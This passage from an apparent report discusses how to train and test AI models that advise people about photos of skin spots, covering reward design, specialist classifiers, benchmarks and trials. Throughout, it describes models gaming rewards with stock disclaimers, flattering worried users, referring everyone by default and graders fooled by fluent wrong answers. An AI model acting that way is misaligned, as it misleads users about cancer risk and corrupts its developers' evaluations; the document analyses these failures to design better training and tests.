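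The assistant can compare a probability trained this way with the threshold in its private reasoning and tell the user only what to do. Leaving the number out of the reply also fits OpenAI's default of expressing uncertainty in words.

### How training can go wrong

An assistant that refers everyone may have learned the policy that earns the most reward. Among 1,000 users, 20 of whom have cancer, a model that reads photos as poorly as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the Stanford test would correctly reassure about 224 people and wrongly reassure 4. With k at 32, it would earn 224 − (4 × 32) = 96 points, slightly better than the 0 it would earn by referring everyone. With k at 99, it would earn 224 − (4 × 99) = −172, so referring everyone is the better policy. If the model can't tell users with cancer from those without it, raising the penalty can't make it more careful about which people it reassures.

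Training can also fail to move a model away from always saying "see a doctor". Liu's and Damani's teams both used a method that generates several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every reply says "see a doctor", they all score 0 and none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that photo. To avoid this, a developer can begin with supervised examples that include justified reassurance, such as the reply to the 24-year-old, so that some of the model's replies offer reassurance.

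Too much caution is also easy to overlook. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety audits of medical models look for unsafe answers and not for harmless non-answers. The paper studies Claude Fable 5, whose safety filter sends flagged requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a filter flagged a skin photo, the reply might come from a model that hadn't received the training described here. Developers should therefore test the whole product, including the filter.

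Training on people's preferences creates the opposite risk, that the assistant becomes too comforting. Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer and reward the model for writing the preferred kind. In a *Science* study, participants found flattering AI replies more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return for similar advice, according to the Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*. That study was about social conflicts, but a worried person could easily prefer "this looks harmless" to "show this to a doctor". Anthropic says it has reduced this tendency in Claude, but ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports that the company's data still showed it in a significant share of conversations where people sought personal guidance on subjects including health.

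Raters' preferences between replies to skin photos would look reliable even if they weren't. If 20 of 1,000 photos show cancer, a rater who always prefers the comforting reply will favour the correct one 980 times. The 20 errors are discovered only after a biopsy, long after the user has given the reply a thumbs-up. Developers should therefore reward the advice according to the confirmed diagnosis, and use raters only to judge whether the reply was clear and kind.

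Disclaimers are another easy way for a model to earn rewards without learning to judge lesions. Developers often score long replies against a checklist, as in HealthBench, a test covered in the next section. If "recommends a professional" and "mentions its limits" are on the list, the model can earn both points with the same two sentences for every photo. This is much easier than learning to tell a melanoma from a mole, so the model will probably learn it first.

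One remedy is to train on pairs of cases that differ in one important way. For instance, two users send the same photo of a brown spot, but one says it hasn't changed in years and the other says it has doubled in size since June. The assistant earns the reward only if it gives the right advice to both, so it earns nothing by giving them a standard disclaimer and the same advice. Another useful pair has the same message but different photos, one of a melanoma and one of a mole.

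Models also learn to favor the diagnoses that appear most often in their training images. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* reports that MedGemma called nearly every case of lupus on the skin in one collection a basal cell carcinoma. This is probably because it had seen many more pictures of the cancer than of lupus, though Google hasn't published exactly what was in its training data. GPT-6 Astra overused the same diagnosis in Lynch's test, possibly for a similar reason.

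Having too few pictures of dark skin causes a related problem. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce it by giving a model several groups of specialised parameters and a mechanism that chooses between them partly by skin tone. The training was supervised, although the model's name suggests reinforcement learning. On the darkest skin type, the model was 54.9% accurate, compared with 28.1% for MedGemma 1.5 and 26.0% for GPT-4o mini.

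These figures cover all kinds of skin disease, so they don't show whether the model catches more cancers on dark skin. The design also depends on information about skin tone. In Bhagwat and colleagues' test, ChatGPT seemed to miss more cancers after receiving a badly wrong skin type, so developers should check how a wrong estimate affects a model like this one. Training on more photos of cancers on dark skin would also help, with less risk, but those photos are hard to collect.

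### Improving the assistant's own vision

All of these rewards work better if the assistant can read photos, and some models seem to extract more from a photo than they use. A model that accepts pictures usually has a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write the answer. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* compared a small version of MedGemma with its own encoder. The encoder can diagnose by itself if researchers pick the disease name that best matches its output for the photo. On four collections of skin images, the encoder alone was on average 10 percentage points more accurate than the full model.

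The researchers also covered up the lesion in 200 photos. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually basal cell carcinoma. When the prompt told the model to describe the lesion before naming it, that figure fell to 28%. An assistant that diagnoses a hidden lesion is relying on something other than the lesion. A developer could use such photos in training by rewarding the model for saying it can't see the lesion.

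The researchers made the model more accurate without retraining it by making several changes to how they used it. The table shows how often its first diagnosis was correct on Derm7pt's ordinary close-up photos and on PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone photos.

| Method | Derm7pt | PAD-UFES-20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking directly | 16% | 46% |
| Adding a short description of each possible disease | 27% | 52% |
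| Describing the lesion first | 31% | 62% |
| Letting the encoder shortlist five diagnoses | 35% | 75% |
| All three together | 38% | 85% |

For the shortlist, the researchers trained a very simple classifier on the encoder's output, using eight labelled photos of each disease. The 85% may be too high because MedGemma had already seen PAD-UFES-20 images in training. Even with all three changes, the model misdiagnosed most of the Derm7pt photos. The paper measured how often the diagnosis was right, but not how many cancers the model would refer to a doctor.

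Retraining the model on skin images also raised its accuracy on them. But after training on one skin collection, MedGemma's accuracy on questions about X-rays and other scans fell by 5 percentage points on questions with fixed answer choices and by 15 on open-ended ones. The developer of a general assistant can't accept such losses every time it improves one skill. Mixing other medical tasks into the training might prevent them, and a much larger model might lose less. The paper tested only small open models, so the assistants that most people use may waste less of what their encoders pick up.

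### Calling a specialist classifier

A developer can instead have the assistant send the photo to a specialist classifier, without retraining the assistant's own vision. Such classifiers can be quick to train. Lynch retrained an old network in about twenty minutes, and it classified lesions much more accurately than either assistant.

Frederickson and colleagues tested this arrangement in *GPT Fusion* with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two classifiers. One was a system of 90 networks that had won a melanoma competition, and the other covered a wide range of skin lesions. GPT-5.5 received the classifiers' diagnoses and probabilities as text, without the images, and was instructed to trust the first classifier more on melanoma and the second more on other cancers. The table shows the results on 1,009 lesions.

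| | Melanoma: sensitivity | Melanoma: specificity | Any skin cancer: sensitivity | Any skin cancer: specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 reading the images itself | 72.0% | 60.6% | 84.2% | 53.0% |
| The melanoma system alone | 85.2% | 88.0% | 74.7% | 88.0% |
| The broader classifier alone | 67.2% | 72.3% | 73.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with both classifiers' results | 85.2% | 87.5% | 83.9% | 82.0% |

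For melanoma, adding GPT-5.5 to the best classifier neither improved nor worsened its results. For skin cancer in general, the combination detected more cancers than either classifier alone. It also detected the same share of cancers as GPT-5.5 reading the images alone, with far fewer false alarms. A flag from the combination multiplies the odds of cancer by about 4.7, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.5 alone, and an all-clear multiplies them by about 0.20, compared with 0.30. For a user with a 1% prior, a flag from the combination would mean a chance of about 4.5% and an all-clear about 0.2%, which is enough to change the advice at most of the thresholds discussed earlier.

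This may not be due to the language model. Frederickson and colleagues didn't test a simple formula that combines the two classifiers' probabilities, and such a formula might have done as well. An assistant still has to explain the result to the user, but ordinary software could do the arithmetic.

The classifiers also had dermoscopic images, so a developer would need one trained and tested on phone photos, which would probably perform worse. The developer would also need a way to recognise photos that the classifier can't handle, such as those of a nail or a rash. Adding a component whose purpose is to detect cancer could also make it harder for the developer to argue that its assistant isn't a medical device.

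Even so, calling a classifier looks like the better option for now. A developer can test it separately, recalibrate it for users, and replace it without affecting the assistant's other abilities. The assistant's own vision is still worth improving for tasks the classifier can't do, such as noticing that a photo is out of focus or shows a different spot from the one the user describes.

The assistant would also need training in how to use the classifier's result. GPT-4.1 read some hospital photos correctly on their own but often got them wrong when it was also given a doctor's note, so an assistant could plausibly give too much weight to a classifier's number too. In GPT Fusion, the model had no patient history to weigh against the classifiers' results. A developer could add training cases in which the history and the classifier's result conflict, such as a firm pink lump that has grown for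 six weeks but that the classifier rates as 0.5% likely to be cancer. The assistant should earn the reward only if it tells the person to see a doctor within two weeks.

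## How to test whether it does

Most published tests can't detect the worst failure, which is a person with cancer deciding not to see a doctor. When Bhagwat and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Gemini, they told both to leave out "management or treatment recommendations" and deleted any caveats around the three diagnoses before scoring them. This made sense in a study of diagnosis, but the results don't show what either assistant would have advised.

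### Scoring the advice

A better test would record what the user decides to do after the conversation, and by when. An assistant can give good advice even when its diagnosis is wrong, or diagnose correctly but give advice that leads the user not to see a doctor. Users can also finish the conversation without correct information that the assistant could provide, as many did in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

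A cheap way to get closer to the user's decision is to show each finished conversation to several people without medical training and ask when, if ever, they would see a doctor. A program that searched for the word "dermatologist" would count "see a dermatologist if you're worried" as a referral, though many readers would stay at home. The researchers then compare the readers' answers with the confirmed diagnosis:

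| Confirmed diagnosis | No visit, or watching | Routine visit | Visit within two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma | Missed | Late | Right |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Missed | Right | Usually sooner than needed |
| Harmless lesion | Right | False alarm | Urgent false alarm |

Some advice is conditional, such as "see a doctor within two weeks if it has grown". The readers need the person's history to know whether the condition is met.

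A false alarm in this table can be the right response. If a firm lump has grown for six weeks and turns out to be a harmless cyst, the assistant was still right to send the person to a doctor. The table is therefore much more useful for adding up results over many people than for judging a single reply.

### Whose photos to use

The photos should come from people who are wondering about a spot and have photographed it with their own phones before seeing a doctor about it. Researchers should accept everyone who qualifies, in order of arrival, so that the share of harmless lesions is realistic without adjustment. They should also keep the blurred photos, because asking for a better one is part of the assistant's job.

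Results from specialist classifiers show how much the choice of test images matters. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 competition had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across diagnoses) of 82.0% on familiar images and 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety seen in clinics. Another review, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found that these classifiers did best in specialist settings and worst with smartphones.

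The test photos also need to stay private, or later models may learn the answers. *MedLesionVQA*, a test of how well models interpret photos of the body's surface, used 12,000 images from real patient visits that had never been public. However, the paper gives a GitHub address for the dataset, so the images may not stay private. The best model scored 56.2% on the test, compared with 73.2% for senior specialists.

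### Finding out which lesions were cancer

Doctors won't biopsy thousands of plain brown moles for a study, but if researchers confirm only the lesions that the assistant flagged, they won't find the cancers it missed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people have cancer and the assistant flags 16 of them. If researchers examine only the flagged people, they will find only those 16 cancers and calculate a sensitivity of 100% instead of the true 80%.

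If researchers examined only a random tenth of the people whose lesions the assistant cleared, there would be about a two in three chance that the sample included none of the four missed cancers. It would be best for a dermatologist to examine everyone. If that costs too much, researchers can follow everyone through medical records or a cancer registry, and ask for a second photo after several months.

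Image collections already use substitutes for biopsy, such as the repeated imaging and expert agreement behind many of the diagnoses in Barata and colleagues' test set. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, also accepted confocal microscopy, which scans living skin without cutting it, for the collection that Barata and colleagues trained on. *MCR-SL* (2025), a smaller collection, uses pathology reports for 29 excised lesions and the consensus of four dermatologists for the rest. Consensus is the weakest of these substitutes for this purpose, because a melanoma that looks harmless to the experts will count as harmless in the test.

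A follow-up of one to two years seems reasonable, provided that the records give the cancer's position on the body, so that researchers can match it to the spot in the photo. A slow-growing melanoma may still be undiagnosed after three months, and after five years some of the cancers in the records will be new ones that weren't in the photo.

### Testing a conversation

The test should give the assistant a chance to ask questions. When people send their photos, researchers can also record whether the spot has grown or bled, how old the person is and whether they have had skin cancer before. Later, an actor or a second AI model plays the user, sending the photo with a short opening message and revealing each fact only if the assistant asks for it.

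The simulated user's answers must come from the real person before anyone knows the diagnosis. Otherwise they may reveal the diagnosis, like the scripted answers in the second DermFlow study. The simulated user should also say "a while" or "I'm not sure", as real users do.

Researchers should run each conversation several times, because an assistant can change its verdict on the same photo. If it refers someone with a melanoma in four runs out of five, about one in five users with that photo would get the wrong advice. An average over all photos wouldn't show this, so researchers should also report how many cancers the assistant missed in at least one run. Extra runs don't replace extra patients, because five runs on each of 20 melanomas still test the assistant on only 20 cancers.

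Testers should also vary the opening message. They could ask "Is this cancer?" or "What is this spot?", misspell words, write in another language, or add "my doctor said it was fine". They should sometimes replace "mole" with "lesion", because that change alone stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from diagnosing melanoma in a photo that didn't exist. The right advice is the same in every version unless the new wording adds a relevant fact.

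### Skin tone and cancer type

A single overall score could hide a serious failure on dark skin. The review of equity and generalisability found that AUROC averaged 0.07 lower for darker skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends choosing the groups before the test and reporting the uncertainty for each one. This also stops researchers from publishing only the favourable comparisons.

Researchers should report separate results for at least light, intermediate and dark skin, and for melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma. Nodular and unpigmented melanomas, and those on palms, soles and nails, also need separate results because the usual warning signs fit them poorly. Most of these groups will be too small in a sample of ordinary users. Researchers will have to find extra cases through clinics, including some in countries where most patients have dark skin, and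 keep those cases separate from the main sample.

### How many cancers the test needs

Suppose an assistant misses a share m of all melanomas. The chance that it catches every one of n melanomas in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible, researchers usually look for the m that makes this chance 5%. With 20 melanomas it is about 14%, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. (The corresponding 17% given earlier for the app study comes from a stricter 2.5% limit.)

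The last column assumes that 0.5% of the photos show a melanoma. The true share may well be lower, and the test would then need more photos.

| Melanomas in the test, none missed | Miss rate could still be | Photos needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% | 4,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 12,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 60,000 |

With 60,000 photos, researchers can show that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of melanomas only if it misses none in the test. If it misses one, they would need about 473 melanomas, or 95,000 photos.

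A 1% limit is probably too strict a condition for release, since doctors who examine skin by eye miss far more than that. If the assistant's true sensitivity is about 90%, around 140 melanomas are enough to measure it to within 5 percentage points, though collecting that many still takes 28,000 photos. Specificity is much easier to measure because harmless lesions are plentiful. With 1,000 of them, researchers can measure a specificity of 80% to within 2.5 points.

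The cheapest design is therefore to measure the false alarm rate and sensitivity separately. A few thousand consecutive users would be enough to measure the false alarm rate. To measure sensitivity, researchers could ask patients who are waiting for a biopsy to photograph the lesion with their own phone, then keep the photos from those who turn out to have cancer. A group of busy clinics could collect photos of several hundred melanomas this way. Like the collections of biopsied images, though, this sample would leave out melanomas that look harmless.

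### Three public image sets

Researchers who can't collect their own photos mostly use public collections. Three are especially relevant, and all were used in the accuracy tests described earlier.

| | SCIN | Diverse Dermatology Images | MILK10k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 5,033 cases | 656 photos from 570 patients | 5,240 lesions |
| Source | Members of the public | Stanford clinics | Five centres in several countries |
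| Basis of the diagnosis | One to three dermatologists' reading of the photos | Biopsy | Biopsy or excision for 95.7% |
| Share that are cancers | Very small | 26% | About two thirds |
| History | Often age, duration and symptoms | None | Age, sex and body site |
| Skin tone | Broad, but few of the darkest tones | Three groups of similar size | Mostly mid-range |

SCIN's photos are the closest to what users send. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google showed adverts to American adults who searched for skin problems on their phones, and invited them to contribute one to three photos. The form asked whether the spot was bleeding, growing or darkening, so a simulated user could answer many of the questions an assistant should ask.

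Testers can use SCIN to check whether an assistant copes with poor light, asks sensible questions and avoids frightening people with rashes, but not whether it catches cancer. Growths of any kind, harmless or not, make up less than 5% of the cases, or fewer than about 250, and the dermatologists had no biopsies. More than half of the contributors had noticed their problem within the past week. Fewer than 1.5% had one of the three darkest tones on the ten-point Monk scale.

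Google's method of recruiting people through search adverts may be more useful here than the photos it collected. Researchers could advertise only to people who search for phrases like "mole with irregular border", one of Google's keywords, and ask permission to follow them up. SCIN received a median of 22 submissions a day. At that rate, collecting 60,000 photos would take about seven and a half years, and longer if the adverts were limited to mole searches. But under 10% of the people who searched for each keyword saw an advert, so a larger campaign could collect photos much faster.

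The Diverse Dermatology Images are best for comparing an assistant's accuracy across skin tones, because every diagnosis comes from a biopsy and each of the three skin-tone groups has about 50 to 75 cancers. That is enough to find a large gap, such as Gemini's, but not to show that there is no gap. An assistant that caught all 48 cancers in the darkest group could still miss 6% of such cancers in other photos. The collection has no ages, body sites or histories, so researchers can't use it to test whether an assistant asks good questions.

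MILK10k may be the only one of the three with enough melanomas to measure a low miss rate. *JI-ADF* (2026) lists 360 melanomas, 2,017 basal cell carcinomas and only 597 moles in a training portion of 4,192 lesions. Researchers could give an assistant only the ordinary close-ups, without the paired dermoscopic images. The choice of image matters, since Argenziano (2026), in *Comparative and complementary diagnostic value of dermatoscopy and clinical close-up photography*, found higher sensitivity for cancers with MILK10k's dermoscopic images and higher specificity for moles with its close-ups.

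*MILK10k* (2025), which introduced the dataset of the same name, describes a collection of lesions that someone suspected of being cancer, so the false alarm rate on that dataset means little for ordinary users.

ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark* adds 479 test lesions whose diagnoses are secret, which is a good defence against memorised answers. However, entrants must submit a probability for each of eleven diagnostic categories for every lesion. The score weights the categories equally, so harmless blood-vessel growths count as much as melanoma. Outside researchers can't use these lesions to score advice because they don't have access to the diagnoses.

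### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity don't say whether an assistant is worth following. Net benefit combines them into one score, using the referral threshold p* to set how many false alarms are worth one cancer caught:

net benefit = (cancers flagged ÷ all users) − (harmless lesions flagged ÷ all users) × p* ÷ (1 − p*)

At a 3% threshold, the last factor is 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.031, so each false alarm subtracts about one thirty-second of the credit for catching a cancer. Referring nobody always scores zero. An assistant is useful only if it scores higher than both referring nobody and referring everyone.

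Gemini 3.1 Pro had a sensitivity of 81.3% and a specificity of 22.9% on the Stanford photos. If 2% of users have cancer, it would flag 16.3 of the 20 cancers and 755.6 of the 980 harmless lesions per 1,000 users. Its net benefit is 16.3 − (755.6 × 0.031), or about −7.1 per 1,000 users. The table gives the net benefit for other policies and other percentages of users with cancer.

| Policy, with a 3% threshold | 2% have cancer | 3% have cancer | 5% have cancer |
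| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer everyone | −10.3 | 0 | 20.6 |
| Refer those Gemini 3.1 Pro flags | −7.1 | 1.3 | 18.0 |
| The same, if its specificity were 80% | 10.2 | 18.4 | 34.8 |

Referring nobody scores higher than following Gemini at 2%, and referring everyone scores higher at 5%. Following Gemini scores highest only in a narrow band around 3%, and even at 3% its advantage is equivalent to catching about one more cancer per 1,000 users with no extra false alarms.

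The Stanford lesions were all biopsied, so these figures may greatly understate Gemini's performance. If Gemini kept its sensitivity and cleared 80% of ordinary lesions, as in the last row, it would be the best policy in all three columns. Nobody has measured its specificity among real users, and whether people should follow its advice depends almost entirely on that number.

Researchers should calculate net benefit at several thresholds, since people disagree about the right one. If the threshold is 1% and 2% of users have cancer, referring everyone scores 10.1 and following Gemini scores 8.6, so the order of the policies changes again.

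The score also gives all cancers equal weight. Gemini 3 had 48% sensitivity and 94% specificity in Andrei and colleagues' test. An assistant with those figures would score 7.8 at 2%, well above zero, while missing more than half of the cancers. That might be tolerable if the missed cancers were mostly basal cell carcinomas, but not if they were melanomas. Researchers can give melanoma more weight in the formula, but they should still report the number of missed melanomas beside the score.

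### HealthBench and its successors

Developers mostly report scores for written answers to health questions instead. The best-known test is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is worth positive or negative points, and that criteria can cover whether the reply escalates appropriately, for instance by sending someone to a doctor. Another model, GPT-4.1, is used to check which criteria a reply meets. The score is the share of the available points that the reply earns.

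GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, so it is a reasonable grader on average. HealthBench's weights may be a bigger problem. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival test, objects that people set them by hand without explaining why one criterion counts more than another.

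In an invented example, a reply to the 58-year-old with the growing spot could earn 10 points for advising a visit within two weeks, 5 for explaining the limits of a photo, 5 for listing warning signs and 5 for clear language. A reply that told him to keep an eye on the spot but met the other three criteria would score 15 out of 25, or 60%. *ClinConsensus* tries to reduce this problem by using 30 criteria per case and giving no credit to replies that meet too few of them. But a reply could still meet enough criteria to get credit while failing the one that affects whether he sees a doctor. For skin photos, a reply should get no points unless it advises a visit within the time limit.

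Scores on the original test have risen quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, according to OpenAI. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations between clinicians and a model. The newer test adjusts scores for length because long answers can sway an automatic grader.

| Author of the replies | HealthBench Professional score |
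| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

The first figure is from LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*, a leaderboard of developers' own results, and the others are from Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The leaderboard lists only four models, so it may omit higher scores. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. About a third of the test's conversations come from doctors who were trying to make models fail.

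Small errors in running these tests can also affect the results. OpenAI states in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it revised Astra's HealthBench results after finding a misconfiguration.

None of this shows how well a model handles a photo of a mole. LLM Stats describes HealthBench as a test of text models, and HealthBench Professional appears to contain no images either. The image tests in the Astra system card check whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, an independent ranking, combines tests of medical knowledge, reasoning and office work but has no dedicated test of patients' photos. An assistant could improve on all of these scores while getting worse at noticing melanomas.

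### DermBench and fluent wrong answers

DermBench tests written answers about skin images. Shen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Dermatology MLLMs*, built it from 4,000 images on the dermatology website DermNet. For each image, one AI model described the skin and a second, which was given the diagnosis, wrote the reasoning leading to it. Dermatologists then revised the text until they could give it full marks.

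To test a new model, the researchers ask it to describe and diagnose the image. An AI judge compares the answer with the approved text and gives it up to five points on each of six scales, including accuracy, safety and precision of description. The judge never sees the image, so if the new model mentions a real feature that the approved text left out, the judge can't check it.

On 4,500 answers, the judge's scores differed from dermatologists' by an average of 0.36 points, but a small average can hide rare, large errors. The average difference on the accuracy scale was 0.25, which a judge would also get if it matched the dermatologists exactly on 95 answers out of 100 and was wrong by the full five points on the other five. If those five were confident, well-written reassurances about melanomas, the judge would be useless for this purpose. The published averages don't show whether anything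 like this happened.

All nine models tested on DermBench scored higher for safety than for accuracy. o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 2.6 for accuracy and 4.3 for safety, the highest safety score. The gap isn't necessarily a fault, because a wrong diagnosis can be safe if it comes with good advice. But the models were prompted to give features, reasoning and a diagnosis, not to say when to see a doctor. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a model would tell the right people to see one.

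Shen and colleagues trained a second judge, DermEval, that takes the image as input and doesn't need approved text. Its scores were closer to the dermatologists' scores, with an average difference of 0.18, but the test images came from the same website as its training data.

A developer can check any automatic grader with pairs of replies. In one pair, the replies about a melanoma are identical except that one advises seeing a doctor "within two weeks" and the other "if you're worried". The second should score much lower. Another pair would compare a blunt reply that gives the right advice with a warm, detailed one that gives the wrong advice. If the grader scores the second higher, developers who train against it will get pleasant assistants that give dangerous advice.

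It is safer to have the grader identify only how soon each reply tells the person to see a doctor. Ordinary software can then compare that answer with the confirmed diagnosis, so fluent writing has much less influence on the score. Most tests will include few enough cancers for people to read every reply about them.

### Trials with real users

Even a perfect score on stored photos wouldn't show that people act on the advice. A first trial could follow Bean and colleagues' design. Volunteers would receive a photo and a short history, talk to the assistant as if the spot were their own, then write down what they would do and by when. This would be quick and harmless, and would show whether people remember the time limit. But volunteers with an imaginary mole aren't frightened and don't have to take a morning off work to see a doctor.

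The next step would be a randomised trial among people who are worried about a spot. After someone agrees to take part and sends a photo, a computer randomly assigns them to the assistant or to a good leaflet on when to see a doctor. Assigning people at this point avoids the self-selection and low uptake that made the Dutch app study hard to interpret. Anyone in either group whose answers include an obvious danger sign should be advised to see a doctor.

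The main outcomes to follow are:

- the time from the first question to a diagnosis, for people who have cancer, and how thick any melanoma was by then
- visits to a doctor, both routine and urgent
- biopsies, and how many of them found something harmless
- worry, measured within a few days and again after one and three months
- cancers in people who had understood that they could wait.

A moderate-sized trial could measure some of these outcomes much better than others. With about 1,400 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in visits from 30% to 35%. But if 0.5% of participants had a melanoma, each group would include only about seven people with one. Comparing the time to diagnosis would need tens of thousands of people, or a longer study across several countries. Evidence that an assistant causes too many visits could therefore come long before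 evidence that it saves lives.

### Monitoring after release

Developers already monitor health conversations, but mainly for errors in the text. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the share itself, so the remaining rate could be high or low. Doctors who compared replies for the company found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and necessary referrals than older models or physicians did. Neither check tracked what users were later diagnosed with.

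A developer could track how often the assistant gives each kind of advice about skin photos. If the share of users told to wait rises from 40% to 60% after an update, the developer should check whether the new advice is better. The developer should also test every new version on the same private set of photos before release.

To learn about outcomes, the assistant could ask users after a month whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found. This is simple, but many won't reply, and those who do may differ from the rest, since people who became seriously ill may be the least likely to answer. A cancer registry would miss far fewer melanomas, but using one means linking private conversations to named people's medical records.

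That connection is a serious privacy risk. A chat about a mole may also mention the person's marriage, job or other illnesses, and many users would never have sent it under their own name. Researchers can reduce the risk by linking very little:

1. The user agrees to the study separately from the ordinary terms of service, and can withdraw later.
2. An independent body receives the user's identity and a study number, but no chat.
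3. The developer gives the researchers the study number, the date, the version of the assistant and the level of advice.
4. The registry gives them any later skin cancer diagnosis under the same number.

The developer never finds out which users had cancer. The researchers can measure most of the outcomes above without the photo or the text of the chat, and they never learn who the users are.

If researchers do want the photos, for example to find out why the assistant missed some cancers, they could follow the privacy steps used for SCIN. Ward and colleagues warned contributors that someone might recognise them, removed faces, tattoos and hidden location data, and excluded photos that already had near-copies online. They also masked details shared by fewer than ten people. This masking makes it hard to report results by skin tone and cancer type, because it may hide the details of people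 with melanoma on very dark skin. A secure system that lets approved researchers analyse the full data without downloading it would preserve more of this information.

Following people for two years also takes longer than most models stay in use, so the developer will probably have replaced the version that gave the advice by the time the results arrive. With the users' consent, researchers could store their photos, answers and eventual diagnoses, and test each new version on the same conversations within days. This would show whether the new advice was better, but not whether people would follow it.
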